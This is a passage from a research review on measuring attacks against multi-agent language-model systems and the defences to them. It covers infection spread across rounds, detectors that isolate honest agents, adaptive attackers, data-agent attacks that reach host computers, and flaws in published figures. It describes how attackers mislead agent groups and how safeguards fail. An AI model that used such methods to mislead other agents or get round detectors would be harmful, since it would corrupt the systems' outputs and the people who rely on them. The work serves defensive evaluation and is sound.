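The number of independent observations can determine whether a difference between defences is statistically significant. G-Safeguard's rate in the same test was 31.7%, which is 8.3 points above INFA-Guard's before rounding. The margin of error on that difference is ±7.1 points if all answers are independent, so the difference would be significant. If agents on a task always agree, the margin is ±15.9 points and it would not be. G-Safeguard's two published rates also add up to 100%, so the comparison is probably between 19 failed tasks for G-Safeguard and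 14 for INFA-Guard.

Researchers can recover some precision by giving both defences the same tasks and analysing the difference on each task. Tasks that both defences pass or both fail then add no noise. In one of Miller's examples, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing the scores this way reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

Pairing wouldn't settle the comparison between INFA-Guard and G-Safeguard, though. In the best case for INFA-Guard, it got right every task that G-Safeguard got right, plus five more. If the two defences were equally good, all five differences would favour the same defence 6.25% of the time, just above the usual 5% significance threshold. If INFA-Guard instead gained eight tasks and lost three, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Readers need the results for each task to know which case applies.

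Smaller margins are even weaker evidence. On CSQA in a chain, Pan and colleagues report rates of 21.67% for XG-Guard and 23.67% for BlindGuard, a gap of six answers out of 300. One question on which five agents gave the same answer would account for five of those six. XG-Guard was also slightly ahead in the tree and the star, and tied in the random layout. If all four layouts used the same questions, these results are not independent.

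Separating two good defences would take many more tasks. If agents always agree and there is no pairing, each defence would need about 450 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 31.7% and 23.3%. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes this kind of calculation, clustered standard errors, and a correction for the number of comparisons. The correction matters in tables like Zhou and colleagues', where eight conditions allow 28 pairwise comparisons on each test and some would probably look significant by chance.

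### What repeated runs add

Running the same tasks again shows how much the result depends on luck within a conversation, such as whether an agent happens to give in to an attacker. It does not show how the defence would do on other questions. Miller separates the two sources of variance. If each question is answered *K* times, the variance of the average score is:

(variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ *K*) ÷ number of questions

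More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and more can never reduce it by more than two thirds. For a group of agents, a repeat is a new run of the whole conversation, because the agents within a single run are not separate attempts.

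Repeated runs are enough to compare two defences on a fixed set of 60 questions, where the variance between questions doesn't matter. Most claims about defences extend beyond the questions tested, so the variance matters for them. Zhou and colleagues plot standard deviations, but these measure the spread across the chain, tree and star layouts. If the three layouts shared the same questions, the spread could be small even though a different set of questions would have given a quite different rate.

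## Reading the measure round by round

ASR@1, ASR@2 and ASR@3 are measured after one, two and three rounds of messages. ASR@2 is the share of agents that are wrong at the end of round 2, not the share that went wrong during that round.

A defence can already affect ASR@1. In the G-Safeguard tests, defended and undefended groups start at similar levels in round 0 but are often far apart by round 1, so the detector evidently acts on the answers agents give before they read any messages.

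The rate also changes without a defence, so a defended run should be compared with the undefended run at the same round. Under tool attack, the rate in undefended Qwen3 groups fell from 17.7% after round 1 to 14.3% after round 3. With Inspector running, it fell from 9.0% to 4.7%. Inspector kept the rate lower throughout, but most of the 4.3-point fall between those rounds would probably have happened without it.

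### Five patterns

The table shows five ways a defended group can compare with an undefended one. The G-Safeguard rows come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Zhou and colleagues. The last column is the undefended rate minus the defended rate, so a negative number means the defended group did worse.

| Pattern | Defence and test | With defence, rounds 1, 2, 3 (%) | No defence, rounds 1, 2, 3 (%) | Points saved |
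|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting protection | G-Safeguard, CSQA, DeepSeek-V3, star | 28.75, 29.69, 29.06 | 48.43, 66.25, 74.37 | 19.7, 36.6, 45.3 |
| Recovery | INFA-Guard, tool attack, GPT-4o-mini | 6.2, 3.1, 2.1 | 37.5, 55.8, 67.5 | 31.3, 52.7, 65.4 |
| Fading protection | Challenger, CSQA, Qwen3 | 21.1, 56.3, 72.8 | 50.0, 70.7, 79.3 | 28.9, 14.4, 6.5 |
| Late failure | G-Safeguard, memory attack, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chain | 14.62, 18.72, 38.60 | 15.21, 28.08, 50.88 | 0.6, 9.4, 12.3 |
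| Harm | AgentSafe, GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 7.0, 21.7, 31.3 | 6.7, 13.0, 18.0 | −0.3, −8.7, −13.3 |

Without G-Safeguard, the attack success rate in the DeepSeek-V3 groups rose from 24.68% in round 0 to 74.37% at the end. With it, the rate rose from 25.31% to 29.06%. These rates fit a total of 320 answers, which would mean 159 more wrong answers at the end than at the start without G-Safeguard, and only 12 more with it. The gap between the undefended and defended groups more than doubled between rounds 1 and 3 because the undefended groups kept getting worse while the defended groups hardly changed.

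With INFA-Guard running, more agents stopped failing than started failing, so the attack success rate fell steadily. Part of this decline may come from how the answers were counted, because the three rates may include the copies that replace attackers. The steady decline did not recur on Qwen3, where INFA-Guard's rates in the same test were 4.3%, 2.3% and 3.7%.

Challenger more than halved the attack success rate in round 1, but its protection faded, and it delayed the damage by less than one round. With Challenger, the rate after round 2 (56.3%) was already above the undefended rate after round 1 (50.0%), and the rate after round 3 (72.8%) was above the undefended rate after round 2 (70.7%).

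In round 2, the undefended groups lost a net 41% of the answers that had been right after round 1, and the groups with Challenger lost 45%. In round 3, the losses were 29% and 38%. Challenger's whole benefit therefore came from round 1, and by round 2 both sets of groups got 28.3% of questions right by majority vote. On MMLU with GPT-4o-mini, Challenger went from 12.5 points better than no defence after round 1 to 3.2 points worse after round 3.

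**Late failure.** The attack success rate in the defended Claude 3.5 Haiku groups rose from 13.45% in round 0 to 14.62% in round 1 and 18.72% in round 2, then jumped to 38.60% in round 3. The undefended rate also jumped in round 3, so the gap between the two kept growing. But the share of the rise since round 0 that G-Safeguard prevented fell from about 70% in rounds 1 and 2 to 37% in round 3.

A test that ended after round 2 would have missed most of this. The jump also appears in the tree, where the defended rate rose from 11.11% to 26.32% in round 3, and in the star, where it came in round 2. It seems specific to this model, since none of the other four changed by more than two points between rounds 2 and 3 in the defended chain. Wang and colleagues do not explain the jump.

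AgentSafe, a defence that restricts which agents can see which information and checks their identities, can make results worse. On GSM8K, groups using it gave about one more wrong answer in 300 than undefended groups after round 1, and about 40 more after round 3. But under tool attack with the same model, AgentSafe cut the attack success rate after round 3 from 67.5% to 12.0%, and on GSM8K with Qwen3 it made almost no difference. The harm depends on the combination of defence, task and model.

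Discussion normally corrects some maths errors, so AgentSafe may have blocked useful messages. Running AgentSafe without attackers would test this. If the rate still rose, the defence would be damaging ordinary discussion.

G-Safeguard also increased the attack success rate in one set of tests. When Claude 3.5 Haiku agents in a chain faced tool attacks, the undefended rate was 20.83% after every round, while the defended rate rose from 23.33% to 26.67% and then 29.16%. The defended groups also ended with higher rates in the tree, star and random layouts, by 3 to 8 percentage points.

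### When a detector isolates the wrong agents

Pan and colleagues report a larger reversal in their memory attacks on CSQA. Undefended groups arranged in a chain ended at 21.33%, while those protected by DOMINANT, a general-purpose graph anomaly detector, ended at 40.67%. As with XG-Guard, each time a detector missed an attacker, an ordinary agent lost its links instead.

The published detection scores imply how many agents of each kind the detectors isolated, assuming 60 groups with three attackers and five ordinary agents each:

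| Detector | Attackers isolated, of 180 | Ordinary agents isolated, of 300 | ASR@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 21.33% |
| DOMINANT | 29 | 151 | 40.67% |
| PREM | 80 | 100 | 42.00% |
| TAM | 82 | 98 | 38.00% |
| BlindGuard | 115 | 65 | 12.33% |
| XG-Guard | 159 | 21 | 2.67% |

Choosing three agents at random would catch about 68 attackers, so DOMINANT did much worse than chance. The original group had three attackers and five ordinary agents. DOMINANT left an average of 2.5 of each connected, so the remaining ordinary agents heard relatively more from attackers.

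That can't be the whole explanation, because PREM and TAM did slightly better than chance and left a smaller proportion of attackers than before, yet their groups also ended far above the undefended rate. Isolated agents may have missed corrections from the others. Agent-level rates for rounds 1 and 2 would show whether the damage appeared as soon as the detectors cut the links or built up afterwards.

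The same detectors helped against prompt attacks. On CSQA in a chain, DOMINANT again scored below chance at finding the attackers, but ASR@3 fell from 43.00% to 26.33%. When attackers argue persuasively, cutting links almost anywhere can reduce the damage, so a lower ASR@3 is weak evidence that a detector has found them.

### How infected agents keep an attack going

Protection can fade because agents that attackers have already misled can mislead others. In the eight-agent example, suppose agents 4 and 5 switch to C by the end of round 1, and a defence then silences all three attackers. Agents 1, 2 and 3 still read what agents 4 and 5 write. If agent 3 switches in round 2 and agent 2 switches in round 3, the rate rises from 40% to 60% to 80%, although no attacker has sent a message since round 1.

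Zhou and colleagues found higher failure rates after round 3 when a defence dealt with the attackers but left infected agents alone. That gap overstates the spread, because an infected agent that the defence leaves alone counts as a failure even if it never persuades another agent. In the example, agents 4 and 5 account for 40 of the 80 points, and only the other 40 come from spread. The change over time is better evidence of spread. Zhou and colleagues report that the rate rose by 5% in tool attacks and 7% in memory attacks between rounds 1 and 3, apparently in the groups where infected agents remained.

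*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied the same process over 16 rounds. Groups of ten agents discussed a factual question while zero, one or three attackers argued for a false answer. After every round, the researchers privately asked each ordinary agent for its answer. On average across six models and three sets of questions, 0.6% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer when there were no attackers, 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three.

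With three attackers present, an ordinary agent had a 9% chance of adopting the false answer in a given round when no other ordinary agent had adopted it, and a 66% chance when at least five had. Some of this difference may come from the questions rather than from peer influence, because a question on which five agents have already adopted the false answer is probably one on which agents are easily misled. Showing the same agent the same question with different numbers of peers who have adopted the false answer would separate the two effects.

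False information may also reach agents more easily than corrections do. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) traced true and false testimony through three rounds of discussion. Of the agents that had only the true testimony after round 1, 82.87% had also received the false testimony by round 2. Only 38.31% of those that started with the false testimony received the true one. These percentages measure exposure rather than belief, but fewer than 45% of the agents that had both versions voted for the truth.

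### What a flat rate can hide

INFA-Guard's rate in the memory attack on GPT-4o-mini groups was 6.1% after each of the three rounds. The rate would be the same whether the same agents stayed wrong throughout or some recovered while an equal number of others went wrong.

The table shows two imaginary groups of 100 answers. In both, 30 answers are wrong after round 1 and 30 are wrong after round 2.

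| What happens in round 2 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay right | 70 | 58 |
| Fall (right to wrong) | 0 | 12 |
| Recover (wrong to right) | 0 | 12 |
| Stay wrong | 30 | 18 |
| Rate after round 2 | 30% | 30% |
| New-infection rate | 0% | 17% |
| Recovery rate | 0% | 40% |

The new-infection rate is the share of ordinary agents that were right after the previous round and are wrong after this one. Its denominator is the agents that were right, so in group B it is 12 out of 70. The recovery rate is the share of previously wrong agents that are now right, or 12 out of 30 in group B. If *r* is the previous failure rate, *n* the new-infection rate and *c* the recovery rate, the next failure rate is:

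next rate = *r* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *r*) × *n*

If *n* and *c* stay the same from round to round, the failure rate settles at *n* ÷ (*n* + *c*). That is why group B stays at 30%. If a defence halved group B's recovery rate to 20% without changing its new-infection rate, the failure rate would climb towards 46%. Isolating an ordinary agent completely can reduce both rates, so the effect on the failure rate depends on which falls further.

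*HCP-MAD* (2026) reports results for a standard debate without attackers on MMLU. The share of wrong responses rose from 18.3% to 27.1%, a net change of 8.7 points, but 21% of responses changed between right and wrong. The recovery rate was 33% and the rate of new failures only 18%, yet the group got worse because far more responses started out right than wrong.

Recovery was much rarer in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), where teams of three agents made medical and cybersecurity decisions using evidence that an attacker had altered. After one round of debate, the team's decision had changed from right to wrong in 55 of 232 teams (23.7%) and from wrong to right in 11 of 232 (4.7%).

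The researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong teams, so the overall rise from 50% to 59% wrong depends on that choice. With the same two rates and 20% of teams wrong at the start, the formula gives 38% wrong after the debate. This assumes that the rates would hold for a more typical set of questions.

A new-infection rate calculated this way still includes agents that changed their minds for other reasons. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) looked at questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed. When the agents reconsidered the questions alone, the analysis classed only 3,277 of 5,200 answers as stable, so more than a third were unstable without messages from other agents. The proportion would be lower on easier questions, since these were ones on which the agents already disagreed. Subtracting the new-infection rate at the same round of a no-attack run removes changes of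 this kind.

The correction can differ between rounds. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten copies of a small model debate hard maths problems without attackers, accuracy was 27.7% after round 1, 18.3% after round 2 and 20.7% after round 3. Using the round 1 accuracy as the no-attack baseline for round 2 would make an attack look about nine points more damaging than it was.

The measure also needs a rule for unreadable answers. If an agent's answer is right in round 1, unreadable in round 2 and right in round 3, scoring the unreadable answer as wrong counts an infection and a recovery that never happened. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) leaves out any change in which either answer is unreadable, and counts only honest agents. Some of its analyses also keep only questions where the attacker started with a wrong answer. This would help on GSM8K, where attackers have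 no set answer to defend.

Some defences make a third state necessary. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) models agents as healthy, infected or cured, because a cured agent can be reinfected. In that model, a group recovers only if the cure spreads between agents more easily than both first infections and reinfections. A single failure rate cannot show whether a defence fails to cure agents or cures agents that are then reinfected.

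### What three rounds cannot show

Many undefended groups were still getting worse when the tests ended. In round 3, the attack success rate rose from 55.8% to 67.5% in the tool attack on GPT-4o-mini and from 34.0% to 44.0% in the memory attack on Qwen3. ASR@3 does not show what rate those groups would have reached with more rounds.

In Huang and colleagues' longer runs, about 80% of the final infection had occurred by round 4, and five of the six models reached half their final level within one round. A run of three or four rounds would therefore capture most of the damage in an open discussion where every agent reads all the others.

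Infection rates after round 1 could rank the models in the wrong order. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the lowest rate after round 1 (23%) but the highest at the end (76%).

Discussions without attackers settle after a similar number of rounds. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three agents debated 50 difficult science questions. Both accuracy and the share of questions on which all three agreed changed most in the early rounds and largely levelled off by round 4. Sparse networks would probably take longer, because messages must pass through more agents to reach everyone.

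A study can also end a run when the attack can spread no further, rather than after a fixed number of rounds. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 30 people and their AI assistants, which shared files, for up to 60 time steps. Each run ended when every agent was infected or when the infection could no longer reach any uninfected agent. All 12 runs lasted between 51 and 55 steps, more than twice the 20-step limit in the study's main tests. The steps are not comparable to rounds of discussion, but the stopping rule would work for both.

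#### After the attackers leave

Huang and colleagues found that infection rarely reversed, but their attackers kept arguing through all 16 rounds. To find out whether false beliefs last without that pressure, researchers would have to remove the attackers and let the other agents continue.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, using agents that keep private memories and publish articles on a shared, simulated web. (This is not the NetSafe team.) Some agents promoted a made-up claim, and honest agents that accepted it also published articles supporting it. When the researchers withdrew the promoters but left the articles and memories in place, acceptance among honest agents barely declined.

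Removing attackers may therefore come too late in a system with lasting memory. Corrections aimed at the specific claim worked better than general precautions in these tests, but none eliminated the false beliefs. The claims were invented, so honest agents were unlikely to know a true answer that contradicted them. False beliefs about ordinary exam questions might fade faster.

Recovery from false information can be rare, even when the truth is available to the agents. In one test in *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a malicious agent introduced false information into a discussion of a news article, while the other agents each held part of the true account. Only 12.6% of the discussions that took up the false information early reached a final conclusion without it.

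#### Attackers that try again

The attackers in the G-Safeguard tests take part in the conversation, but their fixed instructions don't include changing their method when a defence stops them. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) gave an attacking model up to 15 attempts against a single defending model and let it learn from each response. The attacks succeeded in 0–1% of contests on the first attempt and in 7.9–16.8% within 15 attempts, depending on the defending model. The success rate was still rising at the 15th attempt.

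In a smaller comparison on three scenarios, an attacker had to learn between attempts to win. One that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while one that could not won none, although both had 15 tries.

Memory also helped the defender. In another comparison, attacks succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the defending model had no memory of earlier attempts and in 31.5% when it did. Memory helped false claims persist in Yu and colleagues' networks, but here it made repeated attacks harder. A longer test should therefore report what each side retains between rounds.

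Jain and colleagues' main figure, ASR@15, is the share of contests with at least one success in 15 attempts. It does not extend the series ASR@1, ASR@2 and ASR@3. More attempts can only raise ASR@15 or leave it unchanged, whereas the agent-level rate can fall from one round to the next.

### Errors in the published sequences

Reading every round can also reveal figures that are probably wrong. In Wang and colleagues' MMLU tests with agents in a chain, the attack success rates without a defense for rounds 1 to 3 are 33.57%, 40.07% and 43.69% for LLaMA-3.1-70b, and 33.57%, 40.07% and 43.68% for DeepSeek-V3. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely in three successive rounds, so one set is probably a copying error.

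The DeepSeek figures are more likely to be the copy. In the other three layouts, undefended DeepSeek groups started between 3.97% and 7.00% on MMLU, but this row starts at 16.36%. The error would affect one of the paper's headline results, that G-Safeguard blocks between 12.50% and 33.23% of infections in chains on MMLU, because the upper figure comes from the DeepSeek row. Leaving out both models' chain results is safer, and without them the largest reduction is 23 points.

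Two undefended results for Claude 3.5 Haiku also look wrong. In the memory attack with a random layout, the rate rises from 16.38% to 63.92%, then falls to 41.53%. The other rates in this test fit a total of 171 answers, but 63.92% does not. A rate of 33.92% would fit and would make the sequence rise smoothly, so the first digit is probably a misprint. On CSQA in a tree, the rate goes from 36.99% to 22.01% to 42.95%, and 42.01% would be a more plausible middle value. As printed, 63.92% makes G-Safeguard look far too effective in round 2, and 22.01% makes it look harmful.

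The paper gives two different final rates for the tool attack on DeepSeek-V3 in a chain with G-Safeguard. The rate is 42.67% in the main results, the same as without a defence, but 50.88% in the round-by-round results, which would mean that the defence made the attack more successful. The rates in the two previous rounds, 49.12% and 50.00%, suggest that 50.88% is correct.

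## What level counts as success or failure

Even a correctly reported rate shows success or failure only when compared with a threshold. Four thresholds are easy to confuse: the size of effect at which one attack counts as a success, the number of bad agents at which a group goes wrong, the round at which the failure rate reaches a chosen level, and the rate at which a defence is good enough to use.

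### When a single attack counts as a success

A multiple-choice question needs no cut-off, because an agent either answers C or does not. Many other effects come in degrees. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested AI systems that answer business questions by running database queries and code. (This is not the G-Safeguard team.) They ran 350 attacks on each of four open-source systems, measured the size of each effect, and set a separate cut-off for each of the attackers' three goals:

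| Attackers' goal | Measurement | Attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system break its rules | How far the effect spreads, from level 0 (blocked) to level 4 (the host computer, the network or unauthorised files) | Level 1 or above |
| Make it report a false figure | Distance from the figure the attackers want | Within 10% |
| Make it waste resources | Text processed or time taken, relative to an ordinary request | More than 5 times |

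The researchers then varied the last two cut-offs. For false figures, the ranking of the systems never changed. As the cut-off tightened from 20% to 1%, the success rate averaged over four attack techniques fell only from 72% to 68% against DeepAnalyze, and from 27% to 15% against LAMBDA.

The cut-off for wasted resources made more difference. These are the average success rates over the four techniques with that goal:

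| System | At least 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | 78% | 38% | 25% | 15% |
| DeepAnalyze | 72% | 41% | 25% | 8% |
| DB-GPT | 61% | 34% | 13% | 3% |
| DataInterpreter | 39% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The paper concludes that its findings "do not depend on a single threshold", and LAMBDA and DeepAnalyze are the two most exposed systems in every column. But DeepAnalyze looks slightly worse than LAMBDA at the threshold of 5 times, while LAMBDA looks almost twice as bad as DeepAnalyze at 20 times. Eight of LAMBDA's runs exceeded a half-hour time limit, and these probably account for more than half of its 15 cases in the last column.

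The researchers published how many attacks reached each level, but did not vary the cut-off for rule-breaking. If every effect from level 1 up counts as a success, attacks succeeded against DB-GPT in 40.7% of cases and against DataInterpreter in 24.0%. If only level 4 counts, DataInterpreter has the higher rate, at 9.3% compared with 0% for DB-GPT. DB-GPT runs code in an isolated container, which kept the attacks from reaching the host computer but did not stop them.

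DataInterpreter's low rates are also less reassuring than they look, because it often failed to connect to the database and reported zero. Zero is far from the figure the attackers wanted, so it counts as a failed attack. *From Monoliths to Swarms* deals with this problem by recording whether the agent ever reached the hostile content. If it did not, and gave no security warning, the trial counts as inconclusive. Suppose that 5 of 100 attacks succeed. If the agents saw the hostile content in all 100 trials, it worked 5% of the times they saw it, but if they saw it in only 10, it worked half the time.

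In a group, the agent-level rate depends on the cut-off for deciding whether each agent has failed. Suppose the correct revenue figure is $100 million, the attackers want $150 million, and five ordinary agents report $100, $104, $138, $144 and $150 million. If an agent fails by reporting a figure within 10% of the attackers' figure, three agents fail and the rate is 60%. A 5% cut-off gives 40%, and a 1% cut-off gives 20%. If an agent instead fails by being more than 1% away from the correct figure, the rate is 80%.

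Measuring how close an agent's answer is to the attackers' figure works only if that figure is far from the correct one. If the attackers wanted $105 million, an agent that correctly reported $100 million would be within 5% of their target and so count as misled.

Researchers can avoid relying on one cut-off by also publishing the graded measurement. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) uses a language model to judge, yes or no, whether the attackers achieved their goal on each task. Alongside the resulting attack success rate, it reports a score from 0 to 1 based on cosine similarity, a common way to compare texts after converting them into lists of numbers.

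### How many bad agents a group can tolerate

When someone outside the group counts one vote per agent, a wrong answer needs about half the votes to win.

The limit is stricter when there is no trusted vote-counter and the agents must work out the result from what they tell each other. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described the difficulty as one of generals who communicate by messenger, some of whom are traitors. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he gave. They showed that *n* generals can guarantee this with *f* traitors only if

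*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

so more than two thirds of the generals must be loyal.

The smallest case shows why half is not enough. Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but lieutenant 2 says he was told to retreat. Either lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, lieutenant 2 reasons the same way and retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things. Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem, because each one can then compare three versions of the order and follow the majority.

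Tolerating two traitors requires at least seven agents (3 × 2 + 1), and tolerating three requires ten, so a group of eight can tolerate only two. The example group has three attackers, which exceeds this limit, even though they would lose a simple vote by five to three if they persuaded no one.

Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message is noticeable. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure exactly. If the generals can also sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, the limit disappears and loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors. Lieutenants can detect a commander who signs two different orders by comparing the orders they received.

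The basic procedure also requires every general to be able to message every other. Some layouts used to test AI agents lack many of these links. In a chain, a traitor in the middle controls everything each half learns about the other, and in a star, a traitor at the hub controls everything the outer agents learn about each other. Without signatures, no number of agents can guarantee agreement when a traitor holds one of these positions.

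#### Agents that change sides

The guarantee covers only whether the generals agree, so they can still agree on a wrong answer. They can use the procedure to share their opinions and then vote, and it ensures that they all count the same votes. If the attackers have persuaded all five ordinary agents to answer C, the procedure will produce a unanimous vote for C.

A persuaded agent can therefore cause two problems. If it still reports other agents' messages accurately, it is loyal in the 1982 sense, and the group will reach agreement, possibly on a wrong answer. If it also begins to misreport what others said, it has become another traitor. A group of eight with two traitors is within the limit, but goes over it once they convert another agent. Developers could prevent misreporting by having ordinary software pass on the messages and count the votes, although the agents could still be talked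 into voting for C. Signatures also prove that agent 6 argued for C but do not stop agent 5 from believing it.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, use a broader definition of faulty that includes agents that follow the procedure but give wrong answers. They add that such an agent may be faulty only temporarily, because discussion can correct it. Under this definition, *f* can fall as well as rise during a run.

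The 1982 proofs require only a maximum number of faulty agents. The formula therefore still holds if *f* includes every agent that will become faulty during the run, provided that the other assumptions hold too, but that number is hard to know in advance. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) overstates the problem when it gives the assumption of a fixed, known number of faulty agents as one reason the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents.

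In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, the limit is 85. Where cheating spread and nobody posted warnings, the number of cheaters rose on average from one to about 58. That is within the limit if each cheater counts as faulty, but the number was still rising when the run ended.

#### Tests with language models

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that language-model agents often exceed the one-third limit. In its first tests, groups in which six of the seven agents were "malicious" still got 70% to 90% of maths questions right. However, the malicious agents were only running on a weaker model. Between 63% and 71% of all the agents' first answers were correct. If the six had always been wrong, that figure would have been at most 14%. The 1982 limit is for traitors that may do anything, so these results do not break it. The tests also used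 only ten questions per subject, chosen to separate strong models from weak ones.

Zheng and colleagues later proposed a method in which agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours. Lee and colleagues tested it with an attacker that always claimed complete confidence. Each group had four agents running on GPT-5, two on the weaker GPT-4o, and one attacker. On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17%.

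One liar among seven agents is within the limit of two, so the number of faulty agents did not predict this collapse. Lee and colleagues count three faulty agents because they include the two weaker ones, but those two started out right 75% of the time. The main problem was that the procedure relied on the attacker's self-reported confidence. When each agent instead scored its neighbours' answers and ignored the worst, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%.

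The same scoring method also worked with more attackers than the formula allows. When four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three attackers on competition maths problems, their accuracy fell from 100% to 93% with the scoring method and to 10% with the confidence method. This result doesn't contradict the theorem either, because agents that can solve every problem alone can check what others tell them, whereas a lieutenant has no independent way to check an order.

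A group can also fail with no bad agents. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number that one of them had started with. The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and negotiated in plain language. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without attackers ended in valid agreement, and larger groups did worse. Many of the other runs reached the 50-round limit without a decision. The formula gives the number of traitors that a group can withstand if it follows a suitable procedure, but these agents had no such procedure.

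### Peak rate and rounds to x%

Thresholds in time are useful when the failure rate rises and falls during a run. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, simulated towns of up to 100 agents that chatted in pairs for 150 rounds, with one agent spreading false information. They define ASR(*t*) as the share of answers at round *t* that match the attacker's chosen answer, and derive two figures from it:

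peak ASR = the maximum of ASR(*t*) over rounds 1 to *T*

R(*x*) = the smallest *t* for which ASR(*t*) ≥ *x*%

Here *T* is the number of rounds in the run. Men and colleagues call the peak the "attack success rate", so a run that peaks at 50% and ends at 10% has an attack success rate of 50%.

Consider two invented defences, A and B, tested over six rounds:

| | Defence A | Defence B | Better defence |
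|---|---|---|---|
| ASR in rounds 1 to 6 (%) | 5, 15, 50, 20, 10, 10 | 10, 20, 25, 30, 30, 30 | |
| Peak | 50% | 30% | B |
| Final value | 10% | 30% | A |
| Average over the rounds | 18.3% | 24.2% | A |
| R(20) | round 3 | round 2 | A |
| R(30) | round 3 | round 4 | B |

For defence A, the rate peaks at 50% in round 3. R(20) is also round 3, because that is the first round in which the rate is at least 20%. Even the choice of *x* changes which defence looks better, because A holds the rate below 20% for longer, while B holds it below 30% for longer.

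The right measure depends on when the system acts. If the agents discuss a question for six rounds and then vote, the final value matters most, and defence A is better. If they can send emails or delete files in any round, a later recovery does not undo the damage, and the peak of 50% is a serious problem. The peak may also understate the problem, because different agents can fail in different rounds. Under defence A, at least half of the agents' answers were wrong at some point, and possibly all of them were.

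R(*x*) can distinguish attacks that have the same peak. In one of Men and colleagues' six-agent towns, the peak was 100% for both an attack designed for single agents and an attack designed to spread. Both reached 50% by round 30, but the spreading attack reached 75% by round 40, while the single-agent attack reached it only by round 80.

It can also exaggerate small differences. In a star-shaped town of 20 agents where very few agents started with relevant knowledge, the rate peaked at 25.26% with no attacker and at 26.31% under the single-agent attack. These rates are consistent with 24 and 25 answers out of 95. Yet R(20) was 20 rounds without the attack and 10 with it, which makes the attack look twice as fast. All the published values of R(*x*) are multiples of ten, so this is probably the smallest difference the test could record.

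Agents that guess will pick the attacker's answer about a fifth to a quarter of the time, because each question has four or five options. A useful *x* therefore has to be well above the rate in a no-attack run. The peak should likewise be compared with the peak of a no-attack run over the same number of rounds, because the highest of many fluctuating values tends to exceed their average even when nothing is spreading.

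Some runs never reach *x*%. Men and colleagues write "150+" for these, which is better than entering 150, since the true value could be much larger or might not exist. Researchers can't calculate an average R(*x*) from "150+" entries, but they could report the share of runs that reached *x*% by each round.

### What level is good enough

The main results for G-Safeguard, XG-Guard and INFA-Guard compare defences with each other and with no defence. These comparisons can show which defence is better, but a developer also has to decide whether it is good enough. A fixed limit on the share of failing agents, such as 5%, is a poor way to decide, because its meaning depends on how many agents there are and what they can do.

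The table shows what a 5% failure rate per agent implies for groups of 8 and 800:

| | 8 agents | 800 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failing agents per task | 0.4 | 40 |
| Tasks with at least one failing agent, if agents fail independently | 34% | almost 100% |
| Tasks with at least one failing agent, if they all fail together | 5% | 5% |
| Tasks with a wrong majority, if agents fail independently | under 0.1% | almost 0% |
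| Tasks with a wrong majority, if they all fail together | 5% | 5% |

If the group gives advice by majority vote and its agents make independent mistakes, a 5% failure rate per agent is a very good result, and adding agents makes the advice more reliable. If each agent can delete files, one failure is enough to do damage, and with 800 independent agents, at least one would fail on practically every task. If all the agents fail on the same tasks, adding more doesn't change either risk.

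A developer can instead set the threshold from the size of the harm. Suppose a successful task is worth *G* and a harmful one costs *L*. The system does more good than harm, on average, only if the share of harmful tasks is below *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If a good answer is worth $10, the break-even point is 20% when bad advice costs $40, and about 0.1% when the agents can destroy records worth $10,000. These are upper limits, since few people would use a system that only broke even, and some harms have no sensible price.

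If one agent's failure is enough to cause the harm, a safe limit on each agent's failure rate is the limit on harmful tasks divided by the number of agents. To limit harmful tasks to 0.1%, each of 8 agents could fail on at most 0.0125% of tasks, and each of 800 on at most 0.000125%. This works however the failures are related, but it is stricter than necessary when agents tend to fail together. Requiring a person to approve every deletion may be easier than reaching such a low failure rate.

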